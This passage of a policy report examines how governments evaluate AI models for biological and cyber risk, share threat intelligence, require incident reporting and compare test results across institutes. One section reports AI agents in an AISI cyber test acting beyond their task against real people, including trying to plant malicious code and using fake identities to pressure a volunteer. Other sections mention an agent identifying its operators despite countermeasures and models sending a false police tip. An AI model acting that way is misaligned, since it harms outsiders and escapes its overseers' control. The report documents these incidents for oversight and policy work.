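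1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 280) ≈ 0.057

or about 6 percentage points either way. The model's 23-point lead over the experts is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky selection of questions. But a reader still can't check whether the official answers are right, or whether the questions have much to do with a real attack.

Testers can also publish scores while keeping the questions private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a system NIST announced in July for grading models on "exclusive data" in selected areas. The public can compare models' scores but has to trust NIST on the quality of the questions.

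A third option is to let outside specialists with security clearance inspect the tests. Liu proposes something similar, with federally funded research centres checking the NSA's assessments. The reviewers could look for wrong answers, biased marking or conclusions that go beyond the data, and publish a summary of how serious any problems were.

The reviewers would need different kinds of access. A statistician could work from anonymised scores, while a virologist would need the questions and answers, and neither would need a copy of the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposes matching security measures to the kind of access a tester has. It draws on consultation with 39 experts and maps six types of access against risks such as model theft and accidental exposure. The paper covers private evaluators testing closed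 models, and the project was supported by Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get. The same approach could still apply to people checking a government's tests.

Reviewers with security clearances would be less independent if the agency under review chose them or could withdraw their clearance. Few people have both the biological knowledge and the clearance, and many of those who do may have worked on the tests. Congress could reduce the agency's influence over reviewers by giving the job to the Government Accountability Office, which already produces classified reports for lawmakers.

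### Limits on access and time

Even an honest and well-reviewed evaluation depends on what the developer provides. Testers with limited access may miss a dangerous ability. They may also overestimate a model if they don't know that the answers to their questions were in its training data.

Short testing periods add to these problems. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared seven days after the model's release. Because of how the developer hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks. They acknowledged that this made the estimate less certain than those for other models.

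Laboratory trials in biology need far more time. The Active Site trial lasted eight weeks, so even the 30 days of early access under the US order would be too short for a similar one. A government that wants laboratory evidence before a model's release would have to rely on a trial with an earlier model.

### AISI's testing incident

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AI agents had been taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, some of it since 25 July. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the affected machines within about an hour of the alert.

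The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

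Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one attempt. The others came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 attempts, or about a fifth. That fraction is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. Some agents reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left online, so the attempts were not independent.

AISI's own choices contributed to the incident. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody monitored the tests as they ran. In some attempts, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible within the rules, although agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

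The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to make the developers' models look powerful, but AISI's admissions about its own security make that less likely. The report is also some evidence that AISI will publish findings that embarrass the companies it depends on for access, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* points out that both developers had recently disclosed similar incidents themselves. Private evaluators have had problems too. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the security company Irregular, explains that a fictional company name in one of the company's tests had accidentally matched a real internet domain.

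AISI has tightened its network controls and added live monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions. Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in these cyber tests. AISI also began checking that agents could solve each task in the intended way and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. It planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Some of the security work was still unfinished in October.

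The biological tests were less exposed, because AISI already had detailed network controls on all its evaluations outside these cyber simulations. But they also use models with reduced safeguards, and questions that AISI wants to keep secret. In a separate experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent confined to a test environment worked out who was operating it and identified AISI by name, despite measures meant to prevent this. AISI therefore has to protect its biological test material from the models it evaluates as well as from human attackers.

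## How governments and developers share threat intelligence

Threat intelligence is information about who might cause harm, what they intend and how they work. Intelligence agencies and AI developers each hold part of it, but neither can freely share its files with the other. Agencies know a lot about hostile states, terrorist groups and weapons, but have to keep much of it secret. Developers can see what people ask their models, but often can't tell who those people are or what their work is for.

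Suppose a biologist asks a model to help plan a study of a toxin that might treat a disease. The developer can read the conversation, which looks like ordinary medical research. An intelligence agency knows that the biologist's institute does secret work for an army but has never seen the conversation, so each could miss the danger on its own. If the developer asks about the institute, even a yes or no answer could reveal what the agency's sources have told it. The developer also can't send the agency every conversation about toxins, because nearly all of them come from innocent people.

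### MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre

In 2026 MI5 launched an AI Threat Assessment Centre to bring together what different parts of the British government know. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre is based in MI5 and draws on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. MI5 already had similar centres for terrorism and for threats from states. Ken McCallum, MI5's head, said the new one would give the government "a single version of the truth", where departments might otherwise offer competing views.

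Ministers can act more quickly on one agreed assessment than on several that conflict. But specialists disagree about how much AI helps a would-be attacker, and an agreed assessment could hide that disagreement. The centre's assessments will be more useful if they record it.

AISI contributes knowledge of what models can do, and its testers could learn about real groups in return. MI5 does not appear to have said how many AISI staff work with the centre, or whether its analysts see unpublished test results.

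There is also no public account of direct contact between the centre and AI companies. AISI could act as a go-between because it already has voluntary testing agreements with several developers. But testing agreements don't necessarily give AISI any information about a model's users.

### A nuclear filter based on classified knowledge

The best-documented case of an agency helping a developer build a safeguard is the US National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) work with Anthropic, which concerns nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year probing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings.

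The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as they happen.

The NNSA couldn't release classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so the two sides then tested the classifier on invented conversations. The NNSA supplied example prompts, Anthropic used them to generate more, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 invented prompts.

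The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. These figures also reveal roughly how many prompts of each kind the test contained. All the mistakes were harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so if h is the harmful share of the test,

0.052 × h = 0.038, which gives h ≈ 0.73

In a test of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been harmful and 80 harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 3,700 of every 100,000 harmless nuclear conversations. The actual rate may be far lower, but the test was too small to establish that.

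Anthropic has since run the classifier on a portion of real conversations. The classifier wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East, but a second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running, but they were using deliberately alarming prompts that a careful weapons engineer would avoid. Anthropic says the classifier performs well in real use, but its account doesn't include detection or false-alarm rates for real conversations.

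The project is still good evidence that an agency can improve a commercial safeguard without giving away its secrets or reading users' messages. Anthropic offered to share the approach with other developers, who could set up similar arrangements with the NNSA.

### Why the same approach is harder in biology

In the United States, the NNSA and its laboratories hold most of the government's knowledge of nuclear weapons design. No agency has a comparable position in biology. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and the country's experts in the field are now spread across defence, health, homeland security and intelligence bodies and universities. A developer that wanted a list of biological indicators would need several of these bodies to agree on it.

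A list of indicators would also be harder to write for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. Few honest users need details of how to design a nuclear weapon, and Anthropic notes that nuclear conversations with AI systems are rare. Questions about viruses and toxins are common, so indicators broad enough to catch a weapons programme would also flag many hospitals and universities.

A list of known dangers can also miss new ones, as Anthropic's filters did in two of its five biological cases. In such cases, the source of a laboratory's funding may be a better sign of danger than the scientific content. Agencies may know who the funder is, but they will often be reluctant to say because doing so could expose an informant or an intercepted message. The nuclear project avoided that problem because its indicators concerned the content of conversations. Its method of testing a filter with invented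 conversations would also work in biology, so an agency could at least tell a developer which kinds of request the filter had missed.

### TRAINS and classified work with companies

The US government's interagency TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) covers chemical and biological security, nuclear security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. Its members contribute expertise, help develop evaluation methods and take part in joint risk assessments. The taskforce can therefore help use secret knowledge to improve tests, but it has no publicly documented role in exchanging information with developers about particular users.

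There does not appear to have been a public update on TRAINS since May 2026, when NIST described it as active.

NIST's agreements with developers allow some testing in classified settings, but little is public about how many company employees have security clearances or what agencies tell them. Clearances would help most with individual cases. A cleared investigator at a developer could learn why an agency was worried about an institute and decide whether to close an account. Clearances are less useful for building filters, because the cleared person could not explain the classified reasons for a rule to uncleared colleagues. An unclassified or less highly classified list, like the one the NNSA prepared, is more practical for that purpose.

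### What developers tell one another

A user whom one company bans can open an account with another, as happened in one of Anthropic's cases. Developers therefore have a reason to warn one another. In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information on three subjects, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

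- Vulnerabilities, such as ways of getting around a model's safeguards.
- Threats, such as information about attackers or their methods.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published about a year later, confirms that the arrangement covers CBRN risks. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, described the arrangement in June 2026 testimony as a private channel for sharing threat intelligence and information about capabilities and vulnerabilities (Meserole, 2026).

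The agreement less clearly covers a warning about a suspicious biologist. A Frontier Model Forum presentation to NIST defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. Using a reseller to get around a ban would probably meet that definition, but worrying questions from a scientist with a legitimate account might not, even though the scientist could be more dangerous. Companies can still warn one another outside the agreement, as Anthropic did when it told other affected developers about the service in its first case.

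Outsiders can't easily judge how well the channel works because it is private. It also doesn't bind developers outside the Forum, and no warning can stop a banned user from downloading an open-weight model.

Developers can volunteer information to governments too. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) gives the example of a company briefing an agency on a new capability or early results from its own tests. Such briefings can be informal and ongoing, and the two sides agree on what would be useful to share. An agency could learn of a problem this way months before anyone was harmed, but only if the company chose to mention it.

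### Duties to report serious incidents

Incident reporting is more formal. A company must tell an authority about something that has already gone wrong, usually by a deadline. Two US states and the EU have passed laws requiring this of the largest AI developers.

| Law | Deadline and recipient | Events that count |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
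| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, to a new office in the state's financial regulator | Close to California's list |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay", to the AI Office; the Code of Practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |

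California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could contribute to such a risk by, for example, providing expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, far more than biological AI tools generally use.

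If a developer finds that a user has probably been working on a biological weapon, and closes the account when nobody has been hurt, none of the three laws clearly requires a report. California's law covers harm that results from a catastrophic risk, so it doesn't cover an attempt that has harmed nobody. Its 24-hour rule only shortens the deadline for events that already count as incidents. New York's law has much the same gap, and the EU's covers only incidents that have led to harm, directly or indirectly. Anthropic's five biological cases would therefore probably fall outside all three laws.

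A report after an attack could still help investigators, but it might come late because the developer may not know its model was involved until police find the attacker's account. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer may also have to update its risk assessment if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. A pattern of biological misuse could meet that condition even if no single case did.

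### Federal and British plans

The White House has asked for more than the state laws require. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website and sent a false murder tip to police in Philadelphia. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

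The statement didn't define an incident either. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force is looking at a broad range of events, including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). A case where a user tricked a model into giving biological help might therefore count as an incident, but one where the user's requests passed through the filters without any trick might not, although it can be the more serious failure.

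A week after the statement, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for a narrower problem, which they call a "control incident". They define this as an incident in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. The definition excludes incidents caused mainly by an adversary's instructions, so it would usually exclude biological misuse, in which the user tells the model what to do.

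Some of the practices would still be useful in a misuse case, including preserving evidence, keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter, and reporting near misses. Hoefer argues that near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. Because successful biological attacks are very rare, most of the lessons have to come from near misses.

Britain has no equivalent duty yet. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would look at how companies could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. They are considering this as part of a cybersecurity bill that aims to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. A reporting duty in that bill might not require companies to report a chatbot user who asks about pathogens.

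### Legal obstacles

Hoefer points out that a developer's candid report of what failed and when its engineers knew would be valuable to a regulator, a prosecutor or someone suing the company. Developers therefore have a reason to report late or to include as little as possible. Legal protection for early reports would reduce that incentive, but if it were too broad, careless companies could escape responsibility by reporting their failures.

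The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets American companies share technical signs of cyberattacks with one another and with the government, shields them from some lawsuits when they do, and exempts the sharing from competition law. The act is due to lapse on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Even if Congress renews it, it would cover only information shared for cybersecurity purposes. A method of breaking a model's safeguards might qualify, but a scientist's questions about a toxin almost certainly would not.

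Developers are rivals, so they have to consider competition law when they share information, unless they have an exemption from it. They can probably tell one another about a new way to bypass their safeguards with little legal risk. Agreeing on which customers to refuse is riskier, because a court could see it as a boycott. The usual precaution is to share the facts and let each company make its own decision.

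Privacy law also limits what a developer can pass on. In the United States, a communications provider may voluntarily give the government a user's messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the matter can't wait. Messages showing months of ambiguous research planning would rarely meet that standard. Outside emergencies, investigators usually need a court order or a warrant to get the messages.

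If an agency told a company to search its users' conversations for certain topics, an American court might treat the company as the government's agent and find the search unconstitutional without a warrant. Agencies take less legal risk when they share general indicators that companies can choose to use in their own safeguards, as the NNSA did.

### The cost of suspecting the wrong person

Even a good filter mostly flags innocent users, so the consequences of being flagged matter. If the developer investigates and finds nothing, the user may lose access for a few days. A report to an intelligence agency is more serious because the user may never learn of it and so can't correct it. The report could affect a visa or a research grant, or put a scientist in danger at home if their name reached their own government.

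Sharing can also multiply mistakes. Suppose a biologist uses models from five developers, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging them. If each developer acts only on its own flags, the biologist has a 1% chance of losing any one account. If every developer automatically bans anyone another has flagged, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of losing all five accounts is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

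Without sharing, it would be one in ten billion. Developers can avoid most of this problem by treating a warning as a reason to investigate. Investigating takes more staff, but it helps them catch real threats, because the second company may have conversations that the first never saw.

Governments could reduce the harm from mistaken reports by telling developers which reports were wrong. Developers would then know which of their signals were unreliable and could restore the accounts of people they had wrongly banned. Secrecy makes this difficult, because an agency that clears some users reveals something about the rest. Agencies could instead give developers occasional totals, such as how many of the past year's reports were worth pursuing, which would reveal much less about any one person.

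## How governments try to make their evaluations comparable

A government that receives another government's test results has to know what the scores mean. Institutes in London and Washington can each test the same model carefully and still report different scores, because scores depend on the testers' methods as well as on the model.

The institutes may have different versions of the model, with one testing a version without safeguards and the other testing the public one. According to NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network of government AI institutes, the companies that host a model can also run it in ways that materially change what it can do. The testers then choose the wording of the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing allowance and a grader, which may be strict or lenient. They also choose the human experts for the baseline,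 so a score of 40% could be above the experts' score in one country and below it in another.

### One model, three scores

In autumn 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the same public tests on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the scores.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, at first | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
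| School maths, after corrections | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

Singapore's first maths score put the model's error rate at about one in ten, nearly three times the rate in its corrected score. The three teams shared their code and records and reviewed the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their software picked out the final answer and how much text it let the model write. A model that reaches the text limit before stating its answer gets no mark, even if its reasoning is good.

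The reading comprehension scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently, not because anyone made a mistake. The UK team gave the model basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples. The US team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. If the three governments had agreed to treat any score above 80 as a concern, only the US score would have met that threshold. The US score is the most relevant to what a skilled user could get out of the model, and the UK score is closer to what a casual user would get, so an average of the two would not describe either user.

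### The Network's exercises

This pilot was the first joint work of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have published three exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
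| November 2024, led by the US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge in 14 languages |
| February 2025, led by Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks |
| July 2025, led by Singapore and the UK | Unnamed models working as agents | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cybersecurity |

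None of the three exercises tested biological risk. The general-knowledge test in the pilot includes some biology questions, but the US institute used it to compare languages. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for later exercises and found none.

The second exercise came closest to covering terrorism, with 100 prompts about violent crime. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Some answers opened with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. An institute that tests only in English could therefore rate a model's safeguards more highly than one that tests in Kiswahili or Malay.

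In the third exercise, the institutes found that using identical settings for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while another hardly changed. If one institute tested both models at a low temperature and another tested both at a high one, they could disagree about which model was better.

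Agreed settings can also go out of date. Seah and colleagues found that doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, though they warned that more capable models might behave differently. A year later, AISI found large gains in cyber tests with limits of up to 50 million tokens. If the Network had fixed its limit in 2025, its members' results would have agreed with one another but would all have understated what the newest models could do.

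### From safety to measurement

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It dropped the word "safety" from its name, as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes. Britain became the Network's coordinator for 2026.

The members set out what they agreed on in February 2026, in a statement that the UK institute published as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed on eight principles. Evaluators should:

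- decide what a test is for before running it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- match the effort they put into getting good performance to the purpose of the test;
- check the quality of their results;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state how uncertain the results are and design tests that reflect real use;
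- consider different languages and cultures.

These principles would rule out some bad practice, but two institutes could follow all eight and still get the reading scores seen in the pilot. The questions the members left open matter more for biology. The members did not settle whether a test should be based on a "risk model" of how an ability could lead to harm, which AISI considers essential for judging risk. They also left open what evaluators should prioritise and share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it.

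In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul and completed their first written guidance, the *Best Practice* document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as support for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments. NAAIMES says evaluators should always grade different models' answers with the same criteria and graders. They may vary the prompts and settings if they want to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model can hold another back.

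Evaluators who adjust their prompts to suit a model may end up fitting them to the questions in the test. The guidance therefore recommends that they tune their methods on 70–80% of the questions and calculate the final score only from the rest. This makes the score less biased but also less precise. AISI's biology set has 280 questions, which would leave about 70 for the final score. For a model that scores 61%, this would raise the 95% margin of error from about 6 percentage points to 11. Two institutes that each used a different 70 questions could easily report scores 10 points apart by chance. The 70–80% figure is only a rule of thumb, and evaluators with a very large set can tune on a smaller share of it.

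The guidance covers only tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out tests of safeguards, AI agents, expert assessment and uplift studies, which provide most of the evidence about whether a model would help someone in practice. The members plan to work on agents next.

### Joint tests by Britain and the United States

The closest cooperation has been between two members, Britain and the United States, which, according to AISI, agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. Britain also made an agreement on evaluation practice with Australia's institute in May 2026 and issued a joint statement on AI safety and security with Germany that June.

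In their first joint test, the US AISI and UK AISI (2024) assessed Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that for biology, the institutes published only the American results.

US AISI and UK AISI reported biology the same way a month later in their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped the US institute with the biological tests. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, o1 did about as well as the best of four earlier models. It did better with software for analysing biological data, particularly on tasks involving DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute chose not to publish its biology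 findings at that time.

The cyber results show why a second set of findings would have been useful. Both institutes compared o1 with the same four earlier models, but each used its own challenges. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 challenges and the best earlier model solved 35%. In the British tests, o1 did worse than the best earlier model, solving 36% of the apprentice-level challenges compared with 46%.

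The American gap is four challenges and the British gap is at most five, so neither is large in absolute terms. Both results fit the institutes' overall conclusion that o1 was largely on a par with the earlier models. A reader who had seen only one result might have concluded that o1 was clearly better or clearly worse than those models. For biology, readers had only the American results.

The 2026 assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 covered only cyber capability. UK AISI and CAISI published one set of scores, rather than two as in the earlier reports. They switched off the external safeguards on the American models used for comparison. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. A single set of scores is easier to use, but it does not show whether the two institutes would have agreed if they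 had worked separately.

### The main written standards

NIST has written guidance for developers and for testers. It issued drafts of the guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024 and January 2025. It asks developers to work out in advance how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, protect the model from theft, have adequate safeguards before release and watch for misuse afterwards. The second draft added material on chemical and biological misuse and asked developers to consider how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

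NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers how testers should choose a test that fits its purpose, run it and report the results. The Network's guidance builds on the draft and repeatedly refers readers to it for detail, which has given it more influence abroad than a national draft usually has. NIST wrote in February 2026 that the Network's consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions. The other members get a detailed method they didn't have to write, but the United States can revise it without them.

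Neither NIST document tells a developer exactly what to publish about a biological test. STREAM does, for chemical and biological benchmarks. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford wrote it with an independent co-author, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks a developer to report:

- what danger the test relates to, and what result would confirm or rule out a worrying ability;
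- how many questions the test has, who or what graded the answers, and whether anyone compared an automated grader with human ones;
- the exact version of the model and which safeguards were active;
- the average score, its uncertainty and the number of runs;
- who the human experts were and how they did;
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

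A reader could use these details to identify most of the causes of disagreement in the Network's pilot. If material is too sensitive to publish, STREAM recommends that the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get top marks for describing a poor test in full.

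STREAM is also voluntary, and neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have adopted it for its own publications. Outsiders use it to assess developers' recent reports, as in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* would meet some of the criteria, since it gives the number of biology questions and describes the experts, but it would fail the requirement to state each model's exact version because it doesn't name the models.

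### Why biology is harder to harmonise

The three institutes in the pilot found the cause of their different maths scores by exchanging code and reading the model's answers together. In biology, both the questions and the answers may be hazardous, so institutes can't freely use this method, which worked best in the pilot.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies and developers. For sensitive tests, the public would learn how the evaluators made and checked the questions, perhaps with some invented examples. Vetted recipients with a legitimate need could see more. The paper names the Network's members as suitable recipients for findings about ways to get around safeguards. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) likewise argues that the British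 and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case.

Secrecy laws make sharing difficult even between governments that trust each other. A test question based on classified intelligence is normally classified too, and the agency that supplied the intelligence usually has to agree before another government can see the question. Only four of the Network's ten members (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes New Zealand. Detailed comparisons of biological tests are therefore more likely between two close allies than across the whole Network.

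The members' expertise is also unequal. Adan and colleagues examined what each institute did in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading them also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of them. The same is true of Canada, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the division of work. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

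In biology the gap is probably wider, because an institute needs specialists as well as computers. In its guidance, the Network tells evaluators to check automated grades against human judgement, which for a virology test means finding virologists. When experts reviewed a sample of AISI's petunia plans, they lowered most of the passing grades. An institute without such experts could run the same software and not discover that its automated grades were too high.

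Governments could partly compare their evaluations without exchanging secrets. Two institutes could run the same harmless biology test, along with their own secret tests, on the same models. Suppose both institutes score a model at 70% on the harmless test, but one scores it at 60% on its secret test and the other at 45%. The secret questions probably differ in difficulty or subject. If the harmless scores also differed by 15 points, the institutes' methods would be the more likely cause, and they could look for the problem in records that are safe to share. This comparison would keep the two governments from mistaking a software fault for a disagreement about danger, though it would not show which secret test better reflects a real threat.

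### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

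The alerts could add something new, because the Network exists to improve methods, not to pass on warnings. The promise of testing adds less, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft already let governments test their models, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide when testing is needed. The Call also sets no common method, so signatories could keep the promise and still produce results that can't be compared.

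The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would seek a proposed Manchester Compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The Compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes China, which is outside the Network and whose state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its own tests for biological risk. Bringing China into an agreement on independent checks would go further than anything the Network has done. But G20 agreements require consensus and are not legally binding, and a text acceptable to both the United States and China might be too general to change how anyone runs tests. The Compact would do more for comparability if it committed governments to a specific reporting standard, such as STREAM's list or the Network's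 guidance.

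## What happens when a result is worrying

Neither AISI nor its US counterpart can stop a company from releasing a model. When their testers find something worrying, they can tell the developer privately and suggest changes. The developer can then strengthen the safeguards, limit access to the model, delay the release or release the model anyway. To force a developer to act, officials need a separate legal power, such as export controls or the EU's power to restrict a model.

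The best response depends on what the test found. A developer can often repair a weak filter within weeks and ask the testers to try again. But it can't easily remove a dangerous ability without making the model worse at ordinary biology, so it is more likely to restrict access.

### Where a test has changed something

The clearest evidence that government tests have an effect comes from changes companies have made to their safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had restructured the filters it uses to block help with weapons because American and British government testers had found a serious weakness in them. At about the same time, OpenAI wrote that AISI had tested its safeguards against biological misuse and sent it more than a dozen reports, some of which led to fixes. Both companies benefit from looking responsive, but both also admitted to flaws.

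Private testers have had a similar effect, as when OpenAI tightened GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals before release after a report from SecureBio.

It is much less clear whether government tests affect release decisions. There appears to be no public case of a government's biological test delaying or stopping a release. Anthropic strengthened Claude Opus 4's safeguards in May 2025, but how much government results contributed to that decision is not public. Tests may have delayed or stopped releases without outsiders knowing, because the institutes publish few biological results and companies have little reason to announce that officials persuaded them to wait.

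### One model released in two forms

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to the public and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the other version, Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic was restricting some biological uses of its models before then. In August it announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company did not offer protein design and other research biology for general use in its most capable model.

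A tiered release lets a developer respond to a high capability score without withholding the model from everyone. For example, a vaccine laboratory can get the full version while the public gets a restricted one. But a capability score doesn't measure whether the public version's safeguards will hold or whether the company will approve the right organisations. Deciding whom to approve is a serious problem in biology, because the users in all five of Anthropic's disclosed biological cases were working scientists. A company that checked only whether an applicant was a real researcher might have approved some of them.

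Anthropic decides who gets Mythos 5.2, and there is no public evidence that a government test led it to split the release.

### The June restriction on Fable 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days, the most drastic US action against a released model. The decision arose from concerns about hacking, not from a government test. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that another company had apparently warned officials of a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The classified tests that the president had ordered that month did not yet exist.

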